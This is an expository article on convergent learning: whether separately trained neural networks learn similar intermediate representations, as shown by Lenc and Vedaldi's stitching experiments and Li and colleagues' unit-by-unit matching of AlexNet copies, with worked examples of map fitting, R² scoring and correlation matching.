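# Do independently trained neural networks learn the same intermediate representations? The evidence from stitching and matching layers

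## What it means for two networks to share a representation

Convergent learning is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to arrive at similar internal representations. The name comes from *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), which compared four image classifiers of identical design. Two networks that start from different random weights end with different weights, even when their design, training data and final accuracy are the same. Yet their intermediate computations can be similar. In many cases, a simple linear map turns one network's internal activations into a usable substitute for the other's. Researchers have studied how often this happens, and how simple the map can be, since about 2014, first in image classifiers and later in language models.

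### Layers, units and activations

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. Running N inputs through the network and recording the activations at a layer with D units gives a table with N rows and D columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for comparing networks, defines the layer's representation as this table. Each row holds the layer's activations for one input, and each column holds one unit's activations for all the inputs.

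The image classifiers in the early studies were convolutional networks. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small patch of weights that slides across the image and produces one number at every position. The grid of numbers from one filter is a channel. Filters in the next layer slide across all of these channels together, so each position in a later layer depends on a larger region of the original image. Pooling steps between some layers shrink the grid. Since a filter applies the same weights everywhere, researchers usually count a whole channel as one unit and treat every position in every image as a separate observation of it.

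This work repeatedly uses AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It has about 60 million parameters in five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected layers (fc6 to fc8), in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. In the version that Li and colleagues trained, conv1 has 96 channels on a 55 by 55 grid and conv2 has 256 channels on a 27 by 27 grid. The next three layers have 384, 384 and 256 channels on 13 by 13 grids. Layers fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 units each and no spatial grid, and fc8 has one unit for each of the 1,000 possible answers.

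Those answers are the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used in an annual recognition contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, gives the contest's history. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) describes the 2012 edition of the data as having 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's highest-ranked category is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the right category is not among the five ranked highest. AlexNet's top-1 error was 39.7% on the 2010 data. The four networks of Li and colleagues had top-1 errors between 41.16% and 41.35% on the 2012 validation images, so they were almost equally accurate. Many later experiments use CIFAR-10,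 a much smaller collection of 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign each token a vector. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a further step that processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token's vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After any layer, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Studies that compare "layer 12" of two language models usually compare the residual stream at that layer.

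### Why comparing weights fails

The obvious way to find out whether two networks are alike would be to subtract one set of weights from the other. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is enough to show the trouble:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = 2h₁ + h₂

Now swap the hidden units, and swap their outgoing weights along with them:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + 2h₂

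For the input (2, 1), the first network has hidden activations (1, 3) and the second has (3, 1), but both output 5. Their outputs agree for every other input too, because the second network adds the same two terms in the other order. Comparing the weights position by position would still show a difference. Averaging the weights produces a network that computes a different function. Its two hidden units are both ReLU(x₁), each with outgoing weight 1.5, so its output for (2, 1) is 6 instead of 5.

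This is permutation symmetry, and it holds for convolutional channels as well as for single neurons. The 96 channels of AlexNet's conv1 alone have about 10¹⁵⁰ possible orders, all equivalent, and training from random starting weights doesn't favour any one of them. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes both this symmetry and a second one, found in ReLU networks. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the function unchanged. A transformer's residual stream allows even more freedom. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it, together with every matrix that acts on it, doesn't change the model's behaviour, so in theory its individual coordinates have no special meaning. In trained models, however, they do have some special significance, which Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*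 provisionally attributes to Adam, a widely used training algorithm.

Comparing activations instead of weights avoids the ordering problem, but it does not guarantee agreement. Adding a third hidden unit to the first network above, h₃ = ReLU(100x₂), with an outgoing weight of zero, does not change the output. But the hidden activations for (2, 1) become (1, 3, 100), and distances between inputs in the hidden layer now depend mostly on a unit that has no effect on the output. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show that two networks with one hidden layer and more units than they need can compute exactly the same function while their patterns of similarity between inputs are nearly uncorrelated. They also give conditions under which choosing the smallest possible weights removes the ambiguity.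 So if trained networks do have similar representations, equal outputs alone cannot explain it. Something in the training, the data or the architecture must favor some of the many possible solutions over others.

### How much translation to allow

Before comparing activations, researchers have to decide which differences count as trivial. They do this by choosing a map class, the set of transformations they allow between the two layers. Two representations are alignable, with respect to that class and some stated measure, if a map from the class turns one into a good substitute for the other. The table below lists map classes from least to most freedom, and its third column gives the freedom each allows for a layer of 96 units.

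| Map class | What it can do | Freedom for 96 units | What success would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing | None | Same units in the same order |
| Permutation | Reorder units | About 10¹⁵⁰ orders | Each unit has its own counterpart |
| Rotation (orthogonal) | Turn or reflect the whole cloud of activations | 4,560 adjustable numbers | Same distances and angles between inputs, spread differently over units |
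| Affine | Also stretch, shear and shift | 9,312 adjustable numbers | Same information in linearly readable form |
| Nonlinear | Bend as well | As much as the designer allows | Little, unless the map is very restricted |

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, treat the three middle rows as separate tests of a representation's form down to its single units, its geometric shape, and its information content. Two networks can pass the affine test but fail the permutation test, in which case it is fair to say that they encode much the same information, but not that they have the same neurons.

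Researchers disagree about how much freedom to allow. The argument for affine maps is that a network's next layer begins with a matrix multiplication, so its weights can be adjusted to undo any invertible linear map of the activations, leaving the rest of the network unaffected. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, accept the algebra but think this argument justifies too much freedom. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, learns faster along directions in which the activations vary widely, so stretching one direction and shrinking another changes how a network trains. They also found that the directions in which activations vary most tend to be similar across separately trained networks. Affine maps ignore this similarity, which is a reason to prefer rotations.

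There is less dispute about nonlinear maps. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) warns that a deep network used as the map can match unrelated representations, and the score then measures the power of the map. As an extreme example, the lower half of network B is itself a nonlinear map from pixels to B's middle layer. A flexible enough map can therefore align raw pixels perfectly with that layer, but nobody would conclude that pixels and B share a representation.

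### Fitting a map and scoring it

Suppose A and B are the activation tables of two networks for the same n inputs, with p units each. The standard procedure, least squares, finds the matrix M that minimises ‖AM − B‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of AM and B. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) give the solutions in closed form in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. With no restriction on M, the best choice is M = A⁺B, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A; when the columns of A are linearly independent, this equals (AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀB. If M must be orthogonal, the best choice is M = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of AᵀB. For convolutional layers, Csiszárik and colleagues give every spatial position its own row, so 1,000 images at AlexNet's conv3 make a table of 169,000 rows and 384 columns.

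Subtracting each column's mean beforehand takes care of the offset in an affine map. The usual score is then

R² = 1 − ‖B − AM‖² / ‖B‖²

which is the share of the variance in B that the fit accounts for. Here is a case small enough to do by hand, with four inputs, two units in each network and the means already removed:

| Input | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
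| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 1 |

Least squares fits b₁ exactly as 2a₁ + a₂. The best fit for b₂ is a₁ − a₂, which gives predictions of 0, 2, −2 and 0, each off by 1. The squared errors add up to 4 and the squared entries of B add up to 32, so R² = 1 − 4/32 = 0.875.

The same table shows that whether two networks count as sharing a representation depends on the class of maps allowed. Each class can be scored by the average correlation between predicted and actual columns. The unrestricted linear map scores 0.91 and the best orthogonal map 0.90, but the best one-to-one pairing, b₁ with a₂ and b₂ with a₁, scores only 0.51. These two toy networks have nearly the same geometry but no matching units.

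R² depends on which network is used to predict the other. The three-unit network in the earlier example predicts the two-unit one perfectly, because it contains both of the other's units, but no linear combination of h₁ and h₂ reproduces h₃ on all inputs. R² also gives most weight to the units that vary most. In the table above, b₁ accounts for 20 of the total variance of 32, so its perfect fit raises the overall R². A high R² does not establish that network B could work with the translated activations, because its later layers may need the small part that the map fails to predict. A stitching layer, a small trainable map that feeds the lower layers of one frozen network into the upper layers of another, tests this directly. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1, compares the two networks' patterns of similarity between inputs without fitting a map.

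The most serious mistake is to score the map on the same inputs used to fit it. If network A had a third unit with activations 1, −1, −1 and 1, the fit for b₂ would become exact and R² would rise to 1. The same would happen with any numbers in the b columns, even random ones, because three independent columns can reproduce every mean-zero pattern over four inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that once a layer has at least as many independent units as there are inputs, any score that is unchanged by invertible linear maps will be the same whatever the layer contains. The problem persists with fewer units. With 1,000 independent observations, 384 channels of pure noise will on average "explain" about 38% of the variance of an unrelated unit.

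The remedy is to fit M on some inputs and compute R² on others. A map that has only memorised noise then scores around zero or below. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), which fits affine maps between activations and known quantities, uses ten-fold cross-validation for its main comparisons, which means splitting the data into ten parts, fitting on nine, scoring on the tenth, and repeating until each part has been used for scoring. Kapoor and colleagues do the same with five parts. In convolutional networks, all positions from one image should stay on the same side of the split, because neighbouring positions have similar activations and a map fitted on some of them could score higher on the rest for that reason alone.

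### How far, and at which depth

Researchers ask how closely separately trained networks can be aligned and at which depth they align best. To answer the first question, they look for the most restrictive class of maps that still gives a good held-out score or a working stitched network. Published answers to the second differ. Li and colleagues found the closest unit-by-unit matches at AlexNet's conv1 and the poorest at conv4. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found that language models' representations predict one another in a central phase of layers. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) reports that agreement between language models is lowest a quarter of the way up and recovers by the final layer.

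## 2014-2015: Lenc and Vedaldi join halves of different networks

Lenc and Vedaldi, at the University of Oxford, built the first stitched networks in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They attached the lower layers of one trained image classifier to the upper layers of another and measured how well the combination still recognised objects. They called these combined networks "Franken-CNNs" (CNN stands for convolutional neural network).

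Lenc and Vedaldi developed the method while studying equivariance, the property that a layer's activations change in a predictable way when the image is flipped, rotated or resized. Turning photographs upside down raised AlexNet's top-1 error from 43% to 75%, and applying a trained linear map to the conv1 activations brought the error back to 43%. They then used the same kind of map to join the first part of one network to the last part of another.

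### Why the map has to be simple

They treat a representation as a function φ that turns an image x into a vector of activations. Two representations φ and φ′ are equivalent if there is a map E for which

φ′(x) ≈ E φ(x) for all images x.

The same E has to work for every image, but the definition by itself is still easy to satisfy. If φ is invertible, meaning that the image can be recovered exactly from its activations, then E = φ′ ∘ φ⁻¹ always satisfies it. This map recovers the image and then runs the second network on it, so it exists even if the second network has random weights.

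Trained layers are not perfectly invertible, but they keep much of the image. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, reconstructed photographs from the activations of an ImageNet classifier and recovered colours and rough contours even from its higher layers. So a sufficiently complicated map between two competent networks probably exists whatever they have learned. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the structure of E matters as well as its existence, and they wanted a simple map, such as a linear one.

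### The stitching procedure

Lenc and Vedaldi joined the lower layers of one network, the sender, to the upper layers of another, the receiver, using a new bank of linear filters called the stitching layer. To join them at conv3, for example, they took the sender's activations after conv3's linear filters but before the ReLU, passed them through the stitching layer, and fed the output to the rest of the receiver. Each stitching filter computes one of the receiver's channels at each grid position from all of the sender's channels at that position. At conv3, the stitching layer has 384 filters with 384 weights each, or about 147,000 weights, compared with 60 million parameters in AlexNet as a whole.

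They froze both half-networks and trained only the stitching layer, on ImageNet training images with their correct labels. If φ₁ is the sender's lower part, φ₂′ the receiver's upper part and y the label of image x, training looks for the E that minimises the average of

ℓ(y, φ₂′(E φ₁(x))),

where ℓ is the same classification loss that trains an ordinary ImageNet network. This is task-loss matching. The formula contains no term for the receiver's own activations φ₁′(x), so the map gets no direct reward for reproducing them. It only has to produce something from which the upper layers can find the right category.

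The alternative is direct matching, which fits E to reproduce the receiver's activations from the sender's. Lenc and Vedaldi had tried both approaches on upside-down images. Up to conv2, direct matching needed fewer training images and gave comparable classification errors. From conv3 onwards, direct matching still reproduced the activations more accurately, but the map trained on labels classified much better.

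Joining two networks can require a map between them even when they differ only in the order of their hidden units, as the two-unit networks from the previous section do. Both output 5 for the input (2, 1), but feeding the first network's hidden activations unchanged into the second network's output step gives 7. A stitching layer that swaps the two activations restores the 5. AlexNet's conv1 has 96 channels, and the networks being joined may differ in more than channel order.

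### Results for AlexNet and its relatives

Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet as the receiver in every case, with three senders of almost the same design. The first sender was CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet that orders its pooling and normalisation steps differently, trained on the same 2012 ImageNet data. The second was trained on MIT Places, a collection of photographs labelled by type of scene, and the third on a mixture of Places and ImageNet. The intact AlexNet had a top-1 error of 43%. The table gives each stitched network's error on the ImageNet validation images, followed in brackets by the stitching penalty, which is that error minus the intact AlexNet's, in percentage points.

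| Cut at | ImageNet-trained sender | Places-trained sender | Mixed-data sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 43% (0) | 43% (0) | 43% (0) |
| conv2 | 46% (3) | 47% (4) | 46% (3) |
| conv3 | 46% (3) | 50% (7) | 47% (4) |
| conv4 | 46% (3) | 54% (11) | 49% (6) |
| conv5 | 50% (7) | 65% (22) | 52% (9) |

Without a map, when the sender's channels went into the receiver in their original order, the error exceeded 99%, close to the 99.9% expected from random guessing among 1,000 categories. With a linear map between the networks, the first layer of any of the three senders could replace AlexNet's with no measurable increase in error.

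After conv1, the penalty never falls with depth, and it depends heavily on the sender's training data. At conv5, it is about three times as large for the Places-trained sender as for the ImageNet-trained one. The penalty for the sender trained on mixed data is in between, but much closer to that of the ImageNet-trained sender. Lenc and Vedaldi took this as support for a common intuition that conv1 and conv2 are generic codes for images while conv5 is specific to the task. They also noted that even the worst combination does far better than chance. A Places-trained network stitched at conv5 included the correct ImageNet category in its top five predictions 61% of the time.

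The stitching layer gave the best result at conv1, where it has the fewest parameters, roughly 9,000. It has about 66,000 at conv2 and conv5 and 147,000 at conv3 and conv4, so a lack of parameters does not explain why error rises with depth.

Some of the success at conv1 can be explained more simply. Lenc and Vedaldi took activations before the ReLU, so conv1 is a linear function of the pixels. Each channel is a weighted sum of the 363 numbers in a patch of 11 by 11 pixels and three colours. If the receiver's 96 filters are weighted sums of the sender's 96 filters, a linear map can reproduce the receiver's conv1 activations exactly from the sender's, whatever the rest of either network does. The two sets of filters only have to pick up roughly the same aspects of small image patches. This is still a real similarity, but a weaker one than agreement at conv4, where three ReLUs and two pooling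 steps separate the activations from the image.

### How much of the penalty comes from the stitching itself

In 2014, Lenc and Vedaldi did not measure how much accuracy a stitching layer loses through imperfect training. They did so in an extended journal version, published online in 2018 and in the 2019 volume of the *International Journal of Computer Vision*. They cut CaffeNet at a layer, inserted a randomly initialised stitching layer, and trained it to reconnect the network to itself. The ideal map here is the identity, so any loss comes from the training procedure. They also repeated the AlexNet experiments, training each map three times from different random starting points and adding the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7. Lenc's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Representation of spatial transformations in deep neural networks*, reports the same experiments.

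The next table gives the average penalties in percentage points, measured from an intact error of 42.5% for both AlexNet and CaffeNet.

| Cut at | CaffeNet to itself | ImageNet-trained sender to AlexNet | Mixed-data sender to AlexNet | Places-trained sender to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| conv2 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| conv3 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| conv4 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 11.0 |
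| conv5 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 18.9 |
| fc6 | not reported | 7.0 | 12.3 | 24.9 |
| fc7 | not reported | 4.8 | 13.7 | 32.9 |

The first column shows that reconnecting CaffeNet to itself at conv2 already carries a penalty of 3.4 points, so nearly all of the conv2 penalty for the three senders could be loss from training. For the ImageNet-trained sender, subtracting the self-stitching penalty leaves 0.5, 1.5, 0.7, 1.2 and 2.1 points from conv1 to conv5. The subtraction is only approximate, because the baseline comes from CaffeNet and the receiver is AlexNet. But it suggests that two networks trained on the same images were close to interchangeable at every convolutional layer, with at most a slight decline at conv5.

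For the Places-trained sender, the same subtraction gives 0.5, 0.7, 4.5, 8.6 and 16.0 points. So the steep change with depth in the original results comes mostly from the difference in training data. A network trained to tell kitchens from bedrooms probably gradually discards distinctions that ImageNet requires, such as those between breeds of dog. This fits the idea that early layers are generic and late ones task-specific, but it is much weaker evidence that networks trained on the same data become less alike with depth.

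### Different architectures and mismatched layers

The journal version, *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2018), also splits equivalence into two one-way relations. A representation φ covers φ′ if a map takes φ to φ′, and the two are equivalent if each covers the other. This distinction matters when the networks differ in quality.

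Lenc and Vedaldi also compared two newer and more accurate classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-50. VGG16 has thirteen convolutional layers in five blocks, followed by three fully connected layers. ResNet-50 has about fifty layers, with shortcut connections that add the input of each small group of layers to the group's output. These networks have no obviously corresponding layers, so Lenc and Vedaldi tried many pairs of cutting points and resized the grids where they didn't match. The table shows the best result from Lenc's thesis for each combination.

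| Sender and receiver | Intact receiver's error | Lowest stitched error | Cutting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to VGG16 | 28.5% | 41.7% | AlexNet's conv1, end of VGG16's first block |
| VGG16 to AlexNet | 42.5% | 34.9% | Last pooling step of each |
| ResNet-50 to VGG16 | 28.5% | 31.4% | ResNet-50's last block, VGG16's last convolutional layer |
| VGG16 to ResNet-50 | 24.6% | Above 90% | All pairs failed |

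VGG16's convolutional layers, followed by AlexNet's fully connected ones, made fewer errors than AlexNet alone, so the stitching penalty was −7.6 points. The penalty therefore measures how useful the sender's activations are to the receiver, not the distance between their representations. A better sender can more than make up for any mismatch.

Stitching different layers of a single network shows the same thing more clearly. Lenc and Vedaldi fed CaffeNet's conv4 activations back in at the conv2 position, so the signal passed through conv3 and conv4 twice. The error was 45.6%, compared with 45.9% when conv2's own activations were sent through a trained stitching layer. Feeding conv2's activations in at the conv4 position, which skips two layers, raised the error to 80.7%. Lenc and Vedaldi say that deep layers cover earlier ones but not the reverse, and suggest that a linear map can "undo"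 several layers. But conv4 does not do the same job as conv2 in any ordinary sense, and the error at the conv2 position did not distinguish them.

Lenc and Vedaldi found that grid size predicts the compatibility of mismatched layers better than depth does. CaffeNet's conv3, conv4 and conv5 all work on 13 by 13 grids, and skipping some of them did less damage than skipping conv2, where the grid also changes size. Part of this effect is a by-product of the method, because resizing blurs or discards detail. But resizing can't explain all of it, since stitches that shrink the grid by the same factor of about two had errors from 59.2% to 95.4%. The comparisons between AlexNet and its relatives are unaffected, because the grids at corresponding layers always matched.

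The complete failure from VGG16 to ResNet-50 is the oddest result. Lenc and Vedaldi suspect that VGG16's lack of shortcut connections makes its features incompatible with ResNet-50's. Another possibility is that training failed. Only an averaging step and a linear classifier follow ResNet-50's last block, so a stitch at that point would be little more than a linear classifier on averaged VGG16 features. It is hard to believe that the best such classifier gets fewer than one image in ten right. If the failed pairs included that one, the result is better evidence of a problem with the optimiser than of incompatible representations.

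Later work gives some support to this suspicion. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stitched DINOv2, a large vision model trained on images alone, into SigLIP2, which was trained on images paired with text. Each model has 24 layers, and the stitching layer was a small nonlinear network. At layer 2, a stitching layer trained on labels from a random start reached only 25.1% accuracy on a satellite-image task. Accuracy rose to 51.7% when Mai and colleagues first trained the same stitching layer to reproduce SigLIP2's final features and then trained it on the labels, so the first attempt had missed information that was available.

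Their accuracy also rose with depth, the opposite of the AlexNet pattern. With label training alone, it climbed from 25.1% at layer 2 to 68.6% at layer 22, and with the better starting point it climbed from 51.7% to 71.8%. Mai and colleagues hypothesise that early layers hold features particular to each model's pretraining, while deep layers hold more transferable ones, which is nearly the reverse of what Lenc and Vedaldi concluded. The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because the satellite-image task was new to both models, and a nonlinear map near the output may simply be better able to adapt to a new task. But the AlexNet result is not enough to establish "early layers align best" as a general law.

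### Limits of the evidence

The original experiment used one trained copy of each of four networks with nearly identical designs. The three repetitions in the later version retrained only the stitching layer, so the small spread between runs shows that the map was stable. It does not show that another pair of networks would give the same penalties. No pair differed only in its random starting weights. AlexNet and CaffeNet came closest, but their architectures also differ slightly.

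Lenc and Vedaldi also didn't test an untrained sender for comparison, a control that Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak later added in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021). Without it, one can't tell how much of a low penalty is due to what the sender learned and how much to a trained linear map's ability to use almost any reasonable description of an image. This matters most at conv1, where even random filters preserve much of the patch. In the journal version, Lenc and Vedaldi tried to map CaffeNet's activations back to the input pixels and run the whole network on the result, but the error stayed above 94%. This shows that the linear map has limits, but not what they are for an untrained sender.

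Training the map on labels further limits what the experiment can show. Lenc and Vedaldi describe covering as φ containing at least as much information as φ′, but their experiment only tests whether φ contains enough for the receiver to classify the object. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) points out that a stitch can succeed between representations that hold different information. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) argue that label-trained maps can be very misleading as a measure of similarity.

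Finally, each filter in the stitching layer could combine all of the sender's channels, so a penalty of zero at conv1 doesn't show whether the two networks' 96 channels match one to one. The penalty could be zero even if no single channel in one network had a counterpart in the other.

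## 2015-2016: Li and colleagues match networks unit by unit

Li and colleagues looked for one-to-one matches between channels, which a stitching layer cannot reveal. For each channel in one network, they searched the same layer of another network for a channel that responds to the same images in the same places. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) describes them as the first, to its authors' knowledge, to ask directly whether independently trained networks learn the same representations. They also compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights, which Lenc and Vedaldi had not done.

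### Four networks that differ only in their starting weights

Li and colleagues trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet, which they called Net1 to Net4, on the 2012 ImageNet data. The original AlexNet ran on two graphics processors, so some of its layers received input from only half the channels below. Li and colleagues removed this split so that any grouping of channels would come from training rather than the design. The four copies were almost equally accurate, with top-1 accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. Differences between their representations therefore can't come from architecture, training data or one network being noticeably better.

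They then ran the ImageNet validation images through all four networks. For unit i of one network and unit j of another, they computed the correlation

c_ij = E[(X_i − μ_i)(Y_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j),

where X_i and Y_j are the two units' activations for the same input, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations. Counting every grid position separately gives about 151 million observations for each channel in conv1 and 8.5 million in conv4. They only compared units in the same layer.

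Correlation ignores the scale of the activations, which varies widely. A conv2 unit in Net1 that responds to horizontal lines has a mean activation of 121.8, while similar units in Net2 and Net4 average about 27. Within a layer, the most active unit's mean is ten to a hundred times that of the least active. Yet when Li and colleagues sorted each network's means from highest to lowest, the four curves nearly coincided except at the top. The distributions are similar, but the same features don't rank equally in them. In conv1, for instance, the most active edge detector is horizontal in Net1 and Net4 but vertical in Net2 and Net3.

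### Two ways to pair units

Semi-matching gives each unit in Net1 its most correlated partner in Net2, even if another unit already has that partner. One-to-one matching uses every unit in Net2 exactly once and chooses the pairing with the highest total correlation. The two can give quite different answers, as in this invented example with three units in each network:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
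| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| a₂ | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| a₃ | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Semi-matching pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁, and a₃ with b₂, for an average correlation of 0.8. One-to-one matching can use b₁ only once, so the best assignment pairs a₁ with b₁, a₃ with b₂ and a₂ with the leftover b₃, for an average of 0.6. This gives a₂ a correlation of 0.2, even though Net2 contains a very similar unit. Semi-matching also depends on the direction of the search. If each b unit is matched to its most correlated a unit instead, the average is 0.67, because b₃ has no good counterpart.

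With three units there are only six possible pairings. Real layers have far more, so Li and colleagues needed a matching algorithm, which took about 11 seconds for conv1 and 12 minutes for conv4. They hoped that pairing units first would allow the weights of separately trained networks to be averaged, an approach later researchers tried.

Semi-matching is still in use. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) chooses the partners on one set of inputs and measures their correlations on another. Li and colleagues used the same images for both steps, but they had so many observations that this probably raised the measured correlations very little.

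The lack of a baseline is a more serious problem. Two layers can have fairly high best-partner correlations without sharing any units, especially if a few strong patterns dominate the activations of both. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) estimates this background correlation by randomly rotating a layer's neurons and repeating the search. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the similarity in conv1 comes from matching units and how much from the overlap between any reasonable sets of edge and colour filters.

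Li and colleagues did check whether correlation was missing more complicated relationships. If x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and y = x², then x determines y completely, but their correlation is zero. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, is 0.92 bits in this case. Its formula is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

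where the sum runs over all pairs of values a and b. Li and colleagues estimated it from 60,000 activation samples for each pair of units, sorted into bins. In conv1, seven of the eight best-matched pairs stayed the same. They published this comparison only for conv1 and conv2, however, so it can't rule out that units in deeper layers have counterparts that correlation misses.

### Matching is worst at conv4

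The next table compares Net1 with Net2. The average correlations come from the code that Li and colleagues released, and the last column comes from the paper.

| Layer | Average correlation, semi-matching | Average correlation, one-to-one | Net1 units with no partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 17% |
| conv2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 37% |
| conv3 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 63% |
| conv4 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 92% |
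| conv5 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 75% |

The middle-to-late convolutional layers were the hardest to match. In conv1, 80 of Net1's 96 channels have a partner in Net2 with a correlation above 0.5, compared with only about 30 of 384 in conv4. Conv4 is the fourth of AlexNet's eight layers with weights, so the poorest matches are near the middle of the network. Matches improve slightly at conv5, but Li and colleagues didn't report results for the fully connected layers, so it's unclear whether the improvement continues.

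Li and colleagues write that the highest matches are in conv1 and conv5, with worse ones in between, but in their results conv5 is worse than both conv2 and conv3. They also contradict this claim in the same paragraph, where they correctly state that conv1 and conv2 are more convergent than the three later layers. They suggest a link to earlier findings by Yosinski and others that the middle layers of a network are especially difficult to optimise.

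The 0.5 threshold makes the changes between layers look more abrupt than they are. From conv3 to conv4, the average semi-matching correlation falls by 0.11, but the share of units without a partner rises by 29 percentage points. The average correlations for conv4 and conv5 differ by only about 0.05, and that difference was measured on just one of the six possible pairs of the four networks. The decline after conv1 is large enough to be credible, but it is less certain that conv4 generally matches worse than conv5. Kapoor and colleagues criticise research on convergent learning in general for relying on a few models, one dataset and one measure.

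Correlations also vary widely around the average within each layer. In conv1, the best semi-matching correlations are close to 1 and the lowest are around 0.3. Li and colleagues displayed the image patches that most strongly activate the eight best-matched and eight worst-matched units in each layer. The worst-matched units had no recognisable counterpart, but the best pairs looked nearly identical in all five convolutional layers, including conv4, so a few units do reappear across networks at every depth.

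Li and colleagues suggest that many other units fail to match because two networks may use different numbers of units for the same job. Net1 might use six filters to represent faces and Net2 five, so one of Net1's filters would end up with an unrelated partner, like a₂ in the example above. This probably happens, but it can't explain most of the missing matches, because semi-matching, which lets units share a partner, raises the average correlation at conv4 only from 0.34 to 0.37. Most of the poorly matched units either have no close counterpart or have one that is spread over several units.

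### Predicting a unit from several others

To distinguish these two possibilities, Li and colleagues trained a mapping layer that predicts each unit in Net2 from a weighted sum of the units in Net1. It has the same form as Lenc and Vedaldi's stitching layer, but they trained it by direct matching instead of on labels. If A and B are the two networks' activation tables, training minimises

‖AM − B‖² + λ Σ |m_ij|.

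The first term is the squared prediction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the map keeps a weight only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Suppose a unit in Net2 has correlations of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05 with three units in Net1 that are uncorrelated with one another, and all the units have a variance of 1. Without a penalty, these correlations are also the best weights. With λ = 0.1 and the first term scaled to half the average squared error, the best weights become 0.7, 0.2 and 0, which removes the weakest connection. Raising λ removes more connections and pushes the map towards a one-to-one matching.

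Li and colleagues took activations after the ReLU and rescaled every channel to have the same variance, since otherwise a few very active channels would have dominated the error. These are their prediction errors for several penalties:

| Layer | No penalty | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.484 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.518 | 0.514 |
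| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.497 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.489 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.477 |

In conv1 and conv2, the error hardly rises until the penalty λ exceeds 0.001, by which point most of the weights are zero. With a penalty of about 0.0025, the conv1 map uses an average of 4.7 of Net1's 96 units to predict each unit in Net2. With a penalty of 0.001, the conv2 map uses an average of 2.5 of 256 units. Li and colleagues concluded that a unit in one network often corresponds to a small group of units in the other.

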